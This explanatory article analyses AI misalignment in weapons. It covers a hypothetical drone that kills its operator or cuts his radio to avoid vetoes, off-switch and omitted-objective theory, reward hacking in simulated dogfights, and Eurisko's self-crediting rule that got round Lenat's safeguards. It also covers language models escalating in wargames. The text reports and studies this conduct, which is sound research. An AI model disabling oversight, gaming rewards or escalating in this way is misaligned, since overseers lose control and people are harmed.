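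More generally, with N sites, a veto rate of v and a penalty c for cutting the operator off, the drone scores N(1 − v) if it obeys and N − c if it cuts him off. Cutting him off scores higher whenever vN > c. An operator who vetoes one strike in twenty is safe here because his vetoes lower the drone's score by only half a point, while vetoing half of them lowers it by five. The drone therefore gains more by cutting off a more careful operator, because he vetoes more strikes.

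The necessary penalty also grows with the length of the mission. It has to exceed vN − c, which is 2 for ten sites and 29 for a hundred. A drone with a penalty of 3 would not attack its operator in any ten-site exercise, but it might in a longer campaign.

Giving the drone a point for every veto it obeys would make obeying score 10, but it would also let the drone earn points without limit. Because a veto uses up no missile, the drone could keep proposing strikes on school buses and waiting for the operator to refuse.

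The War Zone asked why the designers would only deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could block such attacks entirely, for instance by limiting where the drone can fire. A no-fire zone around the base would protect both the operator and the tower. The drone could still fly behind a ridge where the radio signal can't reach it. The designers could forbid that too, but Hitch's warning about criteria that need one constraint after another also applies here.

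A simpler fix is to require a "go" signal before the drone can launch a missile. Killing the operator, destroying the tower or hiding behind the ridge would then leave it unable to fire. In Hamilton's version, a human gave the final go, so the drone's plan should have failed unless it treated silence as permission or could get around the lock on its weapons. The War Zone raised this problem, asking whether the drone was free to rewrite its own parameters. The drawback of requiring a signal is that an enemy can disarm the drone by jamming the radio, so a commander who expects jamming has a reason to choose a drone that fires unless someone stops it.

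### What the drone would need

A high-scoring plan does no harm if the drone cannot find it or carry it out. The story depends on three features that a weapon may not have.

The drone has to represent the veto as an obstacle. Something in its software must connect the operator or the tower with the loss of points, though it doesn't need an idea of what an operator is. The drone also has to be able to act against the veto, which means its weapons can reach the tower and its software accepts the tower as a target. Finally, search or training has to find the plan.

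A drone that searches through possible plans would contain a model of the world in which destroying the tower stops the vetoes. It would use that model to score each plan and pick the highest-scoring one, so it could select an attack on the tower without anyone suggesting it.

Training would produce the same behavior less directly. Suppose a stray missile hits the tower early in one of every 10,000 simulated missions, or 100 times in a million. Those missions tend to score 9 while most others score 7, so training strengthens whatever led to the stray shot. Eventually the drone may fire at the tower on purpose, in the sense that it does so reliably whenever there are vetoes to avoid.

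The drone could learn through practice to attack the tower only if the programmers had put a destructible tower into the simulation and made the vetoes stop when it fell. Testing in a simulation without a tower would not reveal the problem, so a drone that plans by search could pass every test and then encounter a tower for the first time in the field.

### The critics and the reply

Many weapons, such as guns with hand-written firing rules, don't represent vetoes, search for plans or learn from scores. The BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* reports that all the defence and AI experts interviewed were very sceptical of Hamilton's original claim. Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering, told the BBC that engineers always add a second computer to aircraft controls. It is programmed with old-style techniques and can "pull the plug" as soon as the first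 computer does something strange.

Wright's second computer guards well against a drone that turns round and aims at its own base. It guards less well against one that drops behind a ridge, because drones often have good reasons to fly there. Its programmers have to decide beforehand what behaviour counts as strange.

Another complaint is that such stories distort the debate. Wood (2023), who studies the ethics of war, argues in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that Hamilton's words reinforced a narrative that critics of autonomous weapons had already been building. After the correction, they kept citing the case as proof that the world needs law to guarantee human control. Wood thinks this is somewhat beside the point, since the drone in the story did have a human controller. He also worries about how developers will respond if every failure in testing leads to calls for a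 ban. In 2007, six F-22 fighters lost their navigation and fuel systems and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line. Their makers fixed the fault quickly. Wood suggests that, under enough public pressure, a manufacturer that knew about such a fault might keep its aircraft away from the date line until a war took them across it.

*The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws*, published by Forever Wars, replies that the Air Force's denial misses the point. The Pentagon had spent a decade promising that a person would stay in control of lethal force, and that promise means little if the machine can remove the person. The article also notes that the drone used good tactics, because pilots who attack air defences normally disrupt enemy communications first, although the drone disrupted its own side's communications instead.

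Wood partly agrees. He treats the story as a real alignment problem of the kind that testing is meant to find. He also describes two benchmarks for future weapons proposed by Andrew Hill and Gregg Thompson of the US Army War College. In one, testers put a robot in a situation it is poorly equipped for and let it discover new ways to fight. In the other, the robot departs from its orders to serve a larger aim. Wood says a drone that attacked its operator would clearly fail, but would show some of the ingenuity these benchmarks test for.

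The critics are right about a gun with fixed rules, and probably about most weapons in service when Hamilton spoke. The main weakness in their case is that armed forces want weapons that can find their own way around obstacles, and each step towards that adds one of the missing features. Software agents have already exceeded their instructions in tests. Fortune (2025) reported a Palisade Research study in which AI models told to beat a strong chess program often cheated. None of this makes an attack on an operator likely, but the critics' reassurance depends on the weapon's design and has to be checked again for each new weapon.

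### Wiener's warning and instrumental goals

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, described the general problem in 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* considers machines that, once started, act too fast for people to interfere. Wiener wrote that anyone who uses such a machine had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. In war, he argued, a machine that had learned strategy from war games might win on points while sacrificing every national interest, including the country's survival.

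Wiener warned that people could fail to stop a machine because it is too quick for them. The operator of Hamilton's drone has plenty of time to interfere, but his interference lowers the drone's score, so the highest-scoring plan takes away his power to interfere.

Theorists call this an instrumental goal, something a system pursues because it helps with the objective, even though it earns no points itself. Hamilton's drone, for example, earns no points for silencing its operator. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, keeping the present objective and gaining resources, would help with almost any objective. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* compared the drone with Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose only objective is to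 make paperclips. The machine would make fewer paperclips if it were switched off, so if people might do that, it has a reason to prevent them.

"Almost any objective" needs qualifying, because in the drone example cutting the operator off scores higher only when vN > c. With three sites left, the drone would save an expected 0.9 points and lose 1, so obeying would score higher. A weapon that flies for twenty minutes against three targets has much less to gain from resisting a veto than one that runs a campaign for a month.

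The theory describes which plans score well, but it doesn't predict what a particular trained system will do, because the system may never have tried those plans in training. A drone that had obeyed vetoes in every practice mission might keep obeying them when disobedience would score higher, but its designers would be relying on that habit without having measured how strong it was.

### When an objective leaves something out

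Hamilton's imaginary trainers left the operator's safety out of the drone's objective. After adding it, they found that they had also left out the safety of the communication tower. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much harm such omissions can do in general.

The model represents the world as a list of L attributes that people value, s₁ to s_L. Utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited by the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources are fully in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute k has a floor bₖ below which it can't fall. A person gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only J of the attributes (J < L), and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as possible.

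The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy covers. That would increase the proxy, so the state couldn't have been final.

For example, a drone patrol might have ten flying hours a day to divide between hunting missile sites and watching a road that refugees use. If it spends x hours hunting and y hours watching, the day is worth √x + √y to the commander, so each extra hour on one job adds less than the hour before. The patrol starts with one hour of hunting and nine of watching, worth 1 + 3 = 4. Then software whose objective counts only hunting hours takes over the schedule and moves hours from watching to hunting. At first this helps, and at five hours each the day is worth 4.47. But the software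 continues until all ten hours go to hunting, when the day is worth 3.16, less than before the software took over.

An incomplete objective doesn't always make things worse. If an hour of hunting were worth 2 and an hour of watching 1, no matter how many hours the patrol had already spent on each, the same software would raise the day's value from 11 to 20. The second theorem gives two conditions under which an omission must eventually do serious damage. Roughly, the first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Exactly, for every level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded.) Diminishing returns, as in the patrol's square roots, are the typical way to meet this condition. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. For any level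 of utility, however bad, the robot will eventually drive utility to that level or below if the omitted attribute can fall low enough. This holds for every proxy that leaves out even one attribute.

In Hamilton's drone story, the omitted attribute is the operator's power to intervene. Removing that power lets the drone destroy three more sites, so a thorough enough optimiser will remove it.

Real weapons differ from the model in two ways. The robot in the model optimises forever, but a drone with an hour's fuel may land before its score and its commander's interests diverge. In the model, lowering any omitted attribute also frees something the robot can use. That's true of an operator's veto and of the stock of interceptors, but a drone gains nothing by damaging a chapel fifty miles from the nearest missile site. The theorems are therefore a warning about omitted attributes that compete with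 the objective, and a designer can list at least some of those.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but the robot has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has written down. The second is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals. The patrol's commander could check the schedule every few days and stop the software once the hours had reached five and five.

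If the robot might do unlimited damage for a negligible gain, the person's safest choice is to switch it off at once rather than revise its objective. To guarantee that revising the objective brings an improvement, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot wastes nothing, that the proxy covers the attributes the person currently cares about most, and that the world changes slowly compared with the person's reactions. The last assumption relates to Wiener's worry about speed. The robot also must not hinder the person from changing the objective, which is what the drone in Hamilton's story did.

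### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at Berkeley had already looked for conditions under which a machine would not disable its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that aims to do what is good for a human is considering an action, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to that person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to allow the action or switch the robot off.

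Suppose a drone is considering a strike that is worth +10 to its operator with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

If the drone waits for an operator who always judges correctly, he will allow the strike when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6.

Waiting is the best option by a wide margin, so a drone with this aim has a reason to keep its radio working. An operator who vetoes a strike shows the drone that the strike was one of the bad ones. In general, if u is the unknown value of the action, waiting gives the average of max(u, 0), which is never less than the better of acting at once and doing nothing.

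The drone benefits from the veto only if it is uncertain about the strike's value. If it is certain that the strike is worth +10, acting immediately and waiting for a perfect operator both give 10. If the operator wrongly vetoes the strike 10% of the time, waiting gives an average of 9, and the drone does better by ignoring him.

Hamilton's drone is certain in this sense. Its designers have told it to pursue points, one per site, and a veto can't change that rule or give the drone any information about its score. In the off-switch game, the designers have instead told the drone to pursue the operator's ends, which it knows imperfectly.

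Even an uncertain drone has less reason to wait for an unreliable operator. Suppose that he makes the wrong choice with probability e, both for good strikes and for bad ones. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

At an error rate of 10% this is 4.6, and at 30% it is 1.8. It reaches zero at 6/14, or about 43%. Above that, the drone does better by dropping the strike without asking. The drone would therefore defer even to an operator who is only slightly better than a coin toss.

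But the threshold falls quickly as the drone becomes more confident. If the operator errs 10% of the time, the drone does better to act without him once it is more than about 95% sure that a strike is good. If the drone learns from the operator's decisions, it becomes more useful but also loses the uncertainty that made it defer to him. And if its confidence is misplaced because its model of what the operator wants is wrong, it will bypass him when it most needs correcting.

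Sometimes a machine should override a person. Before his work on AI testing, Hamilton helped develop a system that takes control of an F-16 to stop it from flying into the ground. According to Robinson and Bridgewater, he told the conference that pilots had resisted it for taking over the aircraft, although it saves lives. A pilot who has passed out will always fail to pull up, and a system that waited for his permission would let him crash. The off-switch game also favors overriding the pilot in this case, provided the system's estimate of his error rate is accurate. It offers no protection if a weapon's estimate wrongly rates its operator as incompetent.

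### Whose veto, and whose ends

The game has one human, but a weapon has an operator, a commander and a state, and they may disagree. Economists study delegation with a similar pair of roles, a principal who assigns a task and an agent who carries it out.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's objective to a contract between the system and its designer. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and some things are too hard to describe or verify. An agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't mention hurricanes, but if one destroys the crop, both sides can probably work out what they would have agreed. Law and custom fill the gaps in human contracts, so a pilot ordered to destroy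 missile sites doesn't need a clause forbidding him to shoot his controller. The drone in Hamilton's story had no such unwritten terms to draw on.

An employee also has interests of his own, which is why economists spend so much effort on incentives. A machine gets its objective from its designer, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that once it is running with an imperfect objective, it and its users are in effect playing a game in which each does well at the other's expense. They call such systems "weakly strategic" and reserve "strongly strategic" for more advanced systems that might rewrite their own rewards or manipulate people. A conflict over a veto therefore doesn't require a strongly strategic system, though the drone that misleads its operator is closer to that kind.

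LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that delegation can also go wrong when the principal can't see or verify what the agent is doing, even if the objective is perfect. An operator who sees the battlefield only through the drone's camera is in this position. Rewarding the drone for approved strikes makes his approval more important but doesn't help him check what he is approving.

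LaCroix also argues that alignment is always relative to someone. Suppose a missile site stands next to a clinic. The operator can see patients at the door and vetoes the strike. The commander has bombers arriving in twenty minutes and would accept the risk to the clinic to protect their crews. Neither of them knows that their government has privately promised an ally not to attack anything in that province. A drone that attacks would be aligned with its commander and misaligned with its operator and its state. LaCroix thinks it makes no sense to call a system simply "aligned" when it serves many people with different aims.

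Armies have a better answer to this than most organisations, because rank settles whose orders prevail. But the operator, the most junior of the three, is the only one who has seen the patients. If the drone ignored him whenever a superior's orders conflicted with his, the commander would lose information that might have changed his mind.

The off-switch game has the same difficulty, because someone has to define what counts as an operator's error. Suppose the drone is designed to serve the commander, who disagrees with half of the operator's decisions. By the commander's standards, the operator errs 50% of the time, even if the operator has never made a mistake by his own standards. If the drone estimates an 80% chance that the commander would value a strike at +10 and a 20% chance that he would value it at −20, acting at once has an expected value of 4, while waiting for the operator has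 an expected value of 2. The drone would therefore bypass the operator's veto because doing so better serves the commander.

The patients at the clinic have no place in the chain of command and no veto. LaCroix would count them as stakeholders, people whom a system affects but who had no part in building or running it. He concludes that deciding whose interests count is a job for institutions more than for engineers. But a weapon's designers can't leave the question open in the meantime, because a drone that obeys its operator already puts the operator's judgement ahead of the commander's whenever the two disagree.

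## Experiments with learning agents in simulated combat

Hamilton's drone was hypothetical, but programs have been learning to fight in simulators for more than forty years. Some found high-scoring tactics that their designers had not planned.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

In reinforcement learning, the program that learns from rewards is called an agent. Numbers inside it determine how likely it is to take each action in each situation. After a batch of practice fights, the training software changes these numbers to make the actions that led to a high total reward more likely.

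Training is slow if the only reward is for winning. A new agent flies almost at random and rarely wins, and a defeat after four minutes doesn't show which turn was the mistake. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) warns that relying on the final result alone often makes exploration inefficient and training unstable. Its agent receives 1,000 points for a victory, −1,000 for a defeat and 0 otherwise. Throughout the fight, the agent also gains points for pointing its nose at the enemy from a suitable distance and loses points when a missile is approaching. Engineers call this reward shaping.

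A shaping reward for good position, which is a proxy for winning, can lead an agent to pursue position for its own sake. Suppose an agent gets 5 points for every second it spends behind the enemy, 1,000 points for a kill, and nothing more if the enemy escapes. It is behind the enemy with a shot that can't miss, and 300 seconds remain. Firing earns 1,000 points and ends the fight. Waiting one more second earns 5 points, but if the enemy has a probability p of escaping in that second, the average loss is 1,000p points. Waiting therefore scores higher whenever p is below 0.5%.

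A mediocre agent with a 2% chance of losing the enemy each second does best by firing at once, which scores 1,000 and always gets the kill. A more skilful agent with only a 0.1% chance of losing him each second does best by following him for the full 300 seconds and then firing. Its average score is about 2,040, roughly double the mediocre agent's, but it gets the kill only 74% of the time, and five minutes late.

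An engineer who watched only the score would see steady progress. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a reward hackable if optimising it can reduce the true reward, and recommends logging real measures of task performance separately. Here, a count of kills would reveal the problem.

One fix is to reward the agent for changes in position instead of time spent in a position. The agent could gain 50 points for getting behind the enemy and lose 50 if the enemy shakes it off. Waiting then earns no points and risks losing some, so firing at once scores highest no matter how well the agent flies.

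Designers also use penalties. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent that destroys two opponents and then flies out of bounds is meant to end with a negative total reward. A penalty that is large enough for a short fight may be too small for a longer one, as with the penalties for Hamilton's drone. These papers show how designers try to prevent agents from gaming a reward, which isn't evidence that an agent did so.

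Outside air combat, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, used automated detectors to look for reward hacking in 15,247 training episodes across 15 environments, including Atari video games and simulated robots. When they varied the reward, how often hacking occurred depended strongly on how frequently the agent received rewards and how closely the rewards matched the true objective. Their countermeasures reduced hacking by at most 54.6%, and they expect countermeasures to be harder to use in practice, partly because of false alarms.

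*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with bugs or missing constraints, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. Designers repair a flawed reward by changing what earns points, and a flawed environment by fixing the bug or writing down a rule they had left implicit. The agent that follows the enemy for five minutes exploits a flawed reward. The agent in the best-known early example from simulated combat mostly exploited its environment.

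### Eurisko's fleets

In 1981 a program called Eurisko designed the winning fleet for a tournament of the science-fiction wargame Traveller. Douglas Lenat, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote Eurisko, entered the fleet and played the battles. Each contestant had a trillion credits to spend on up to 100 ships, and more than a hundred pages of rules governed the ships' design.

Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that the program altered fleet designs, ran battles between them and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. This was not reinforcement learning in the modern sense. Lenat reviewed the results every morning, deleting rules he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the program ran some 10,000 simulated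 battles.

Most contestants brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko had started from a similar fleet but ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

In the online forum thread *Eurisko and TCS*, a Traveller player named Pete attributes this to Lanchester's law. In its usual form, the law makes a fleet's strength equal to the effectiveness of one ship times the square of the number of ships. In the first exchange, the enemy's 20 ships sank 15 ships, or 0.75 each, and Eurisko's 96 ships sank 5, or about 0.052 each. The enemy's strength was therefore 0.75 × 20² = 300, and Eurisko's was about 0.052 × 96² = 480. Eurisko's fleet was stronger because it had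 nearly five times as many ships, even though each enemy ship was about 14 times as effective.

Other features of the fleet depended on quirks in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Most of the ships carried a single laser whose only use was to absorb damage.

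The strangest ship was a tiny, unarmed "lifeboat" that practically no weapon could hit. Eurisko discovered its value by accident, when a lifeboat in an otherwise terrible fleet survived round after round of a simulated battle. More computing allows more battles, which makes such accidents more likely to occur. If one happens on average once in 5,000 battles, the chance of seeing it is about 10% in 500 battles and 86% in 10,000.

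Lenat's opponent in the final also had heavily armoured ships, but no lifeboat. Lenat told him that if Eurisko's side were losing, it could leave only its lifeboat in the front line, repair all its other ships and start the battle again, as many times as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

The runner-up's fleet was similar, though less extreme, so it would be an exaggeration to say that no human would have chosen such a fleet. The title of national champion is also doubtful, because *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's blog post, lists three separate American tournaments that year and no play-off between their winners.

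The organisers' new rules for 1982 prohibited repairs, which made the lifeboat almost useless. Lenat and Eurisko won again with a fleet of mostly very fast ships that had no armour. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed out.

### Did Eurisko sink its own ships?

The most repeated story about the 1982 fleet is that it sank its own ships as soon as they were damaged. In an interview decades later, Lenat told the story himself, recalling that the rules had begun to account for a fleet's agility and that sinking a damaged ship raised it again. If a fleet is only as agile as its least agile ship, one damaged ship with an agility of 1 lowers the whole fleet to 1, even if fifty other ships have an agility of 6.

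The written records from the time don't confirm the story. Lenat's 1983 paper describes the 1982 fleet, and Johnson's article reports the 1982 win without describing the fleet, but neither mentions self-sinking. In Pete's thread, one player says that the published rules included no way to scuttle a ship, and Pete thinks the self-sinking sounds like a referee's ruling on the day. Participants in the thread are still looking for a list of the ships in the 1982 fleet.

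A draft of new tournament rules makes the story more plausible. In *TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) suggested letting players abandon a damaged ship, which would then stop counting in the battle. According to a comment in the draft, fleet agility depends only on the ships in the lines or on attack runs. Together, these two changes would make it worthwhile to discard a slow ship. Housman also proposed ending repairs, and Lenat's paper confirms that the organisers did so. They may have adopted the abandonment rule too, but the draft doesn't establish that. The story is probably based on something real, though abandoning a ship may have turned into sinking it over the years.

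Even without the story, the 1981 fleet shows what happens when an objective doesn't restrict the means used to achieve it. A typical victory lost 50 ships, which would have put about 5,000 people at risk with roughly a hundred on each ship. An admiral would probably look for another plan, but Eurisko had no reason to because the tournament's scoring gave the crews no value.

A clearer example of reward hacking happened inside the program. Eurisko gave each of its rules a worth, up to a maximum of 1,000, based partly on the discoveries the rule had produced. One new rule received a worth close to the maximum. Lenat found that it only looked for valuable new ideas and added its own name to the list of their discoverers. Such rules were hard to stop because they had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rules couldn't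 change it.

### Head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight trials

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of a contest between programs flying simulated F-16 fighters. Eight teams had spent less than a year training their agents. The agent from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, beat the other programs and then won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot. The programme's manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, praised the agent's skill "in this limited environment", according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

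Heron's agent turned towards its opponent at the start of each fight, flew straight at him while firing its gun, and swerved away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) reports that the agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Training rules normally forbid American pilots to attack head-on or come within 500 feet of each other. The 500-foot limit prevents accidents and is also useful in war, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the debris and wreck his own engine.

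The agent destroyed 213 computer-controlled opponents and lost its own aircraft 16 times. The human pilot, who had watched its earlier fights, tried to evade its head-on attacks. He survived longer than he otherwise might have but never fired a shot.

The simulation gave the agent perfect information about both aircraft, an important advantage that Aviation Today (2020) notes is never available in a real theatre of war. If two jets fly towards each other at 600 feet per second each, they cover the last 100 feet between them in a twelfth of a second. An error of 100 feet in the enemy's estimated position could then cause a collision, though it would make little difference when chasing the enemy from half a mile behind.

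Whether the tactic counts as specification gaming depends on what DARPA wanted. The contest was to win simulated dogfights, and the agent did. But if DARPA wanted a way of fighting that a pilot could survive in a real aircraft, winning in simulation was only a proxy for that goal.

### Learning the wrong lesson

The agents described so far all scored well on the measure they were given. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the reward is correct, but the agent learns to pursue something that only coincided with the reward during training.

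Eurisko made a related mistake. It lowered its rating of energy guns from 500 to 100 because ships that carried them kept losing. The main problem was that designers could buy enough armour to make a ship immune to the guns. But Eurisko also found that the guns couldn't hit anything at long range, and produced a rule against having many weapons with that limitation. Lenat thought the rule was good, although it missed the main problem. If the organisers had then made armour much more expensive, energy guns might have become an excellent choice, but the rule would still have steered Eurisko away from them.

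That was a mistaken belief about means, whereas goal misgeneralisation is an error in the goal itself. Both can arise because two explanations fit the training equally well. Colijn and Podar base their account of goal misgeneralisation on a 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues, subtitled "Why correct specifications aren't enough for correct goals".

A simulator makes it easy to test whether a drone identifies friendly tanks by their markings or by their direction. In the hypothetical example, the drone never saw a friendly tank driving towards its base in training, so it could have learned either cue. A researcher could reverse the tanks' directions, leave everything else unchanged, and see which cue the drone uses.

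The researcher could then train a second drone with a friendly tank driving home in two of every hundred exercises. Attacking every approaching tank would be wrong in those two exercises, so the reward would favour using the markings. Comparing the two drones would show whether a few exceptions are enough to change what a drone learns. This test would work only because someone had already thought of the tanks' direction as a possible cue. A real battlefield has thousands of other possible cues, such as dust, time of day and the number of vehicles in a group.

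### Is an unexpected tactic a fault?

Armed forces pay for learning agents partly because they hope the agents will find tactics that people have missed. The Center for Public Integrity sees the head-on attacks as a sign that computers can develop novel solutions and that people need to monitor them for unintended consequences. Lenat was untroubled by the loopholes Eurisko found, writing that the goal was to win the tournament, "not break new ground in real warfare".

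Eurisko's tournament result was not misalignment by the test used earlier, because the operator has to reject the result and Lenat was delighted with it. The organisers were not, but they weren't Eurisko's operators. The same fleet design would have been a failure if a navy had asked for it, because Lenat himself thought that little of what Eurisko found might apply to real ships.

A useful test of a tactic is whether it would still work if someone corrected the simulator. The crew of 101 would lose its advantage, because it depends on an odd rounding rule. The large number of cheap ships is more likely to remain effective, because outnumbering an enemy helps in many kinds of combat, although Eurisko's exact mix of armour and missiles depended heavily on Traveller's rules.

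The commander also has to be willing to pay for a tactic that works. Suppose that a head-on attack and a more patient one have the following results in 100 fights:

| Result | Head-on attack | Patient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Only the enemy aircraft is lost | 85 | 75 |
| Only the agent's aircraft is lost | 5 | 10 |
| The two collide and both are lost | 10 | 0 |
| Both survive | 0 | 15 |

If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and anything else 0, the head-on attack scores 80 and the patient attack 65. But under this scoring, a collision that destroys both aircraft counts the same as a fight in which both fly home. The head-on attack destroys 95 enemy aircraft and loses 15 of the agent's side, while the patient attack destroys 75 and loses 10. The head-on attack thus destroys 20 more enemy aircraft but loses 5 more of the agent's, so it is the better choice only if one of the agent's aircraft is worth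 less than four of the enemy's.

A cheap drone might be well below that price, and a crewed F-16 is probably well above it. Peter Singer, a writer on robotics and war, told the Center for Public Integrity that aircraft flown by AI could usefully be sacrificed to draw enemy fire away from human pilots. A commander who wanted to use aircraft this way might welcome Heron's agent. The same learned behaviour can be an advantage in one aircraft and a fault in another, so the agent's reward has to reflect which aircraft it will fly.

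I think the surprise is therefore weak evidence either way.

 The people who ordered the weapon have to look at how the tactic works and what it costs them.

### From the simulator to a real aircraft

DARPA planned from the start to move from simulators to real aircraft, where a head-on pass at 100 feet can kill someone, and to measure how far pilots trusted the software. According to the encyclopedia entry *DARPA AlphaDogfight*, a successor to the AlphaDogfight programs flew in 2024 on a modified F-16 called the X-62A.

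Engineers can build the 500-foot rule into a learning agent in two ways. One is to penalize violations during training. Suppose a win is worth 1,000 points and a close pass raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points. The pass is then worth 100 points on average, so an agent maximizing its score would still make it if the penalty were 50 points, but not if it were 150. The penalty needed depends on how much the agent gains by breaking the rule, which may change as its opponents improve.

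The other way to keep the aircraft apart is to have a separate program take the controls when they are about to come too close. The agent can't break this limit to score more points, but the program has to act early. If two jets are closing at 1,200 feet per second and need two seconds to turn away, the gap shrinks by 2,400 feet during the turn. To keep them 500 feet apart, the program must step in at about 2,900 feet, so it will interrupt some attacks that would have been safe.

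Simulators are good for comparing these methods because researchers can repeat the same fight thousands of times and change one thing. If an agent follows its enemy for five minutes, but no longer does so once researchers remove the bonus for being behind the enemy, they have good evidence that the bonus caused the behaviour. Investigators can almost never rerun a real accident this way.

Researchers can't tell from simulated fights how often fielded weapons will go wrong. If an agent never breaks the 500-foot rule in 3,000 independent simulated fights, they can be about 95% confident that it would break the rule in fewer than one in a thousand fights drawn from the same simulator. That figure doesn't apply to fights with faulty sensors, unfamiliar aircraft or an enemy who has studied the agent's habits.

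## Language models in wargames and as software agents

An engineer can read the score that a simulated fighter pilot learned from, even if the resulting behaviour is surprising. A language model's user instead gives it an order in ordinary text, and the model's response depends on habits it had already formed in training.

### Orders in words

A program with a numerical objective calculates J(a) for each action and chooses the action with the highest value. A language model instead calculates a probability for each possible next word, given all the words so far. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, and the process repeats until the model has written a plan or named an action. Because of this randomness, the same order can produce different actions on different runs. Nobody can inspect the model to find a figure for how it weighs ships against lives.

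The text that a model learns to predict includes a good deal of writing about war and strategy, which shapes these probabilities. In a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's replies and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The raters look for helpful, harmless and honest replies, which is not the standard a commander would use.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested how three OpenAI models responded to a change in their orders. In its wargame, an American carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. The President gives his advisers three priorities, in order of importance: protect the lives of US service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis. The researchers ran the game with and without these priorities.

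Adding these few sentences made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels and to use a new AI-enabled weapon, including in fully automatic mode. GPT-4 became less likely to order ships not to fire unless fired upon, or not to fire without the President's approval, but it did not take any other action more often. GPT-4o changed only in how often it gave the first of those orders. None of the models changed significantly in the second half of the game.

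The researchers call GPT-3.5's shift towards firing dangerous. It doesn't clearly violate the President's instructions, though, because he ranked his priorities without saying how much of one he would give up for another. Suppose firing first would cut expected American deaths that day from 2.0 to 1.9 but raise the chance of war from 1% to 30%. A strict reading of the ranking favours firing, but hardly any president would want that. The model may have pursued the stated goal by means its user would reject.

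Other instructions had no detectable effect. The researchers described every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist, then as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in any model's choices. An officer writing orders for one of these models could not have told from the wording alone which instructions would affect its choices.

### How far the models escalated

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the first widely discussed experiment of this kind. Language models ran eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days, with one model controlling all eight in each simulation. Every day, each nation could send messages and take up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers scored each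 simulation by the severity of the actions.

The researchers tested five models from 2023 in three scenarios: a neutral one, one that began after an invasion, and one that began after a cyberattack. All five showed some form of escalation, often sudden and hard to predict, and most escalated even in the neutral scenario. The nations the models controlled tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases one launched a nuclear weapon.

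Even a rare choice matters when a system makes many decisions. Eight nations deciding daily for 14 days make 112 sets of decisions. If each set had a 1-in-500 chance of including a nuclear strike, about a fifth of simulations would contain at least one.

It is hard to say whether these models pursued the wrong goals. The researchers had given each nation a history and goals, which for some nations included overturning the world order, so part of the conflict came from the instructions. No people played the same nations, so nobody knows how much a human government would have escalated.

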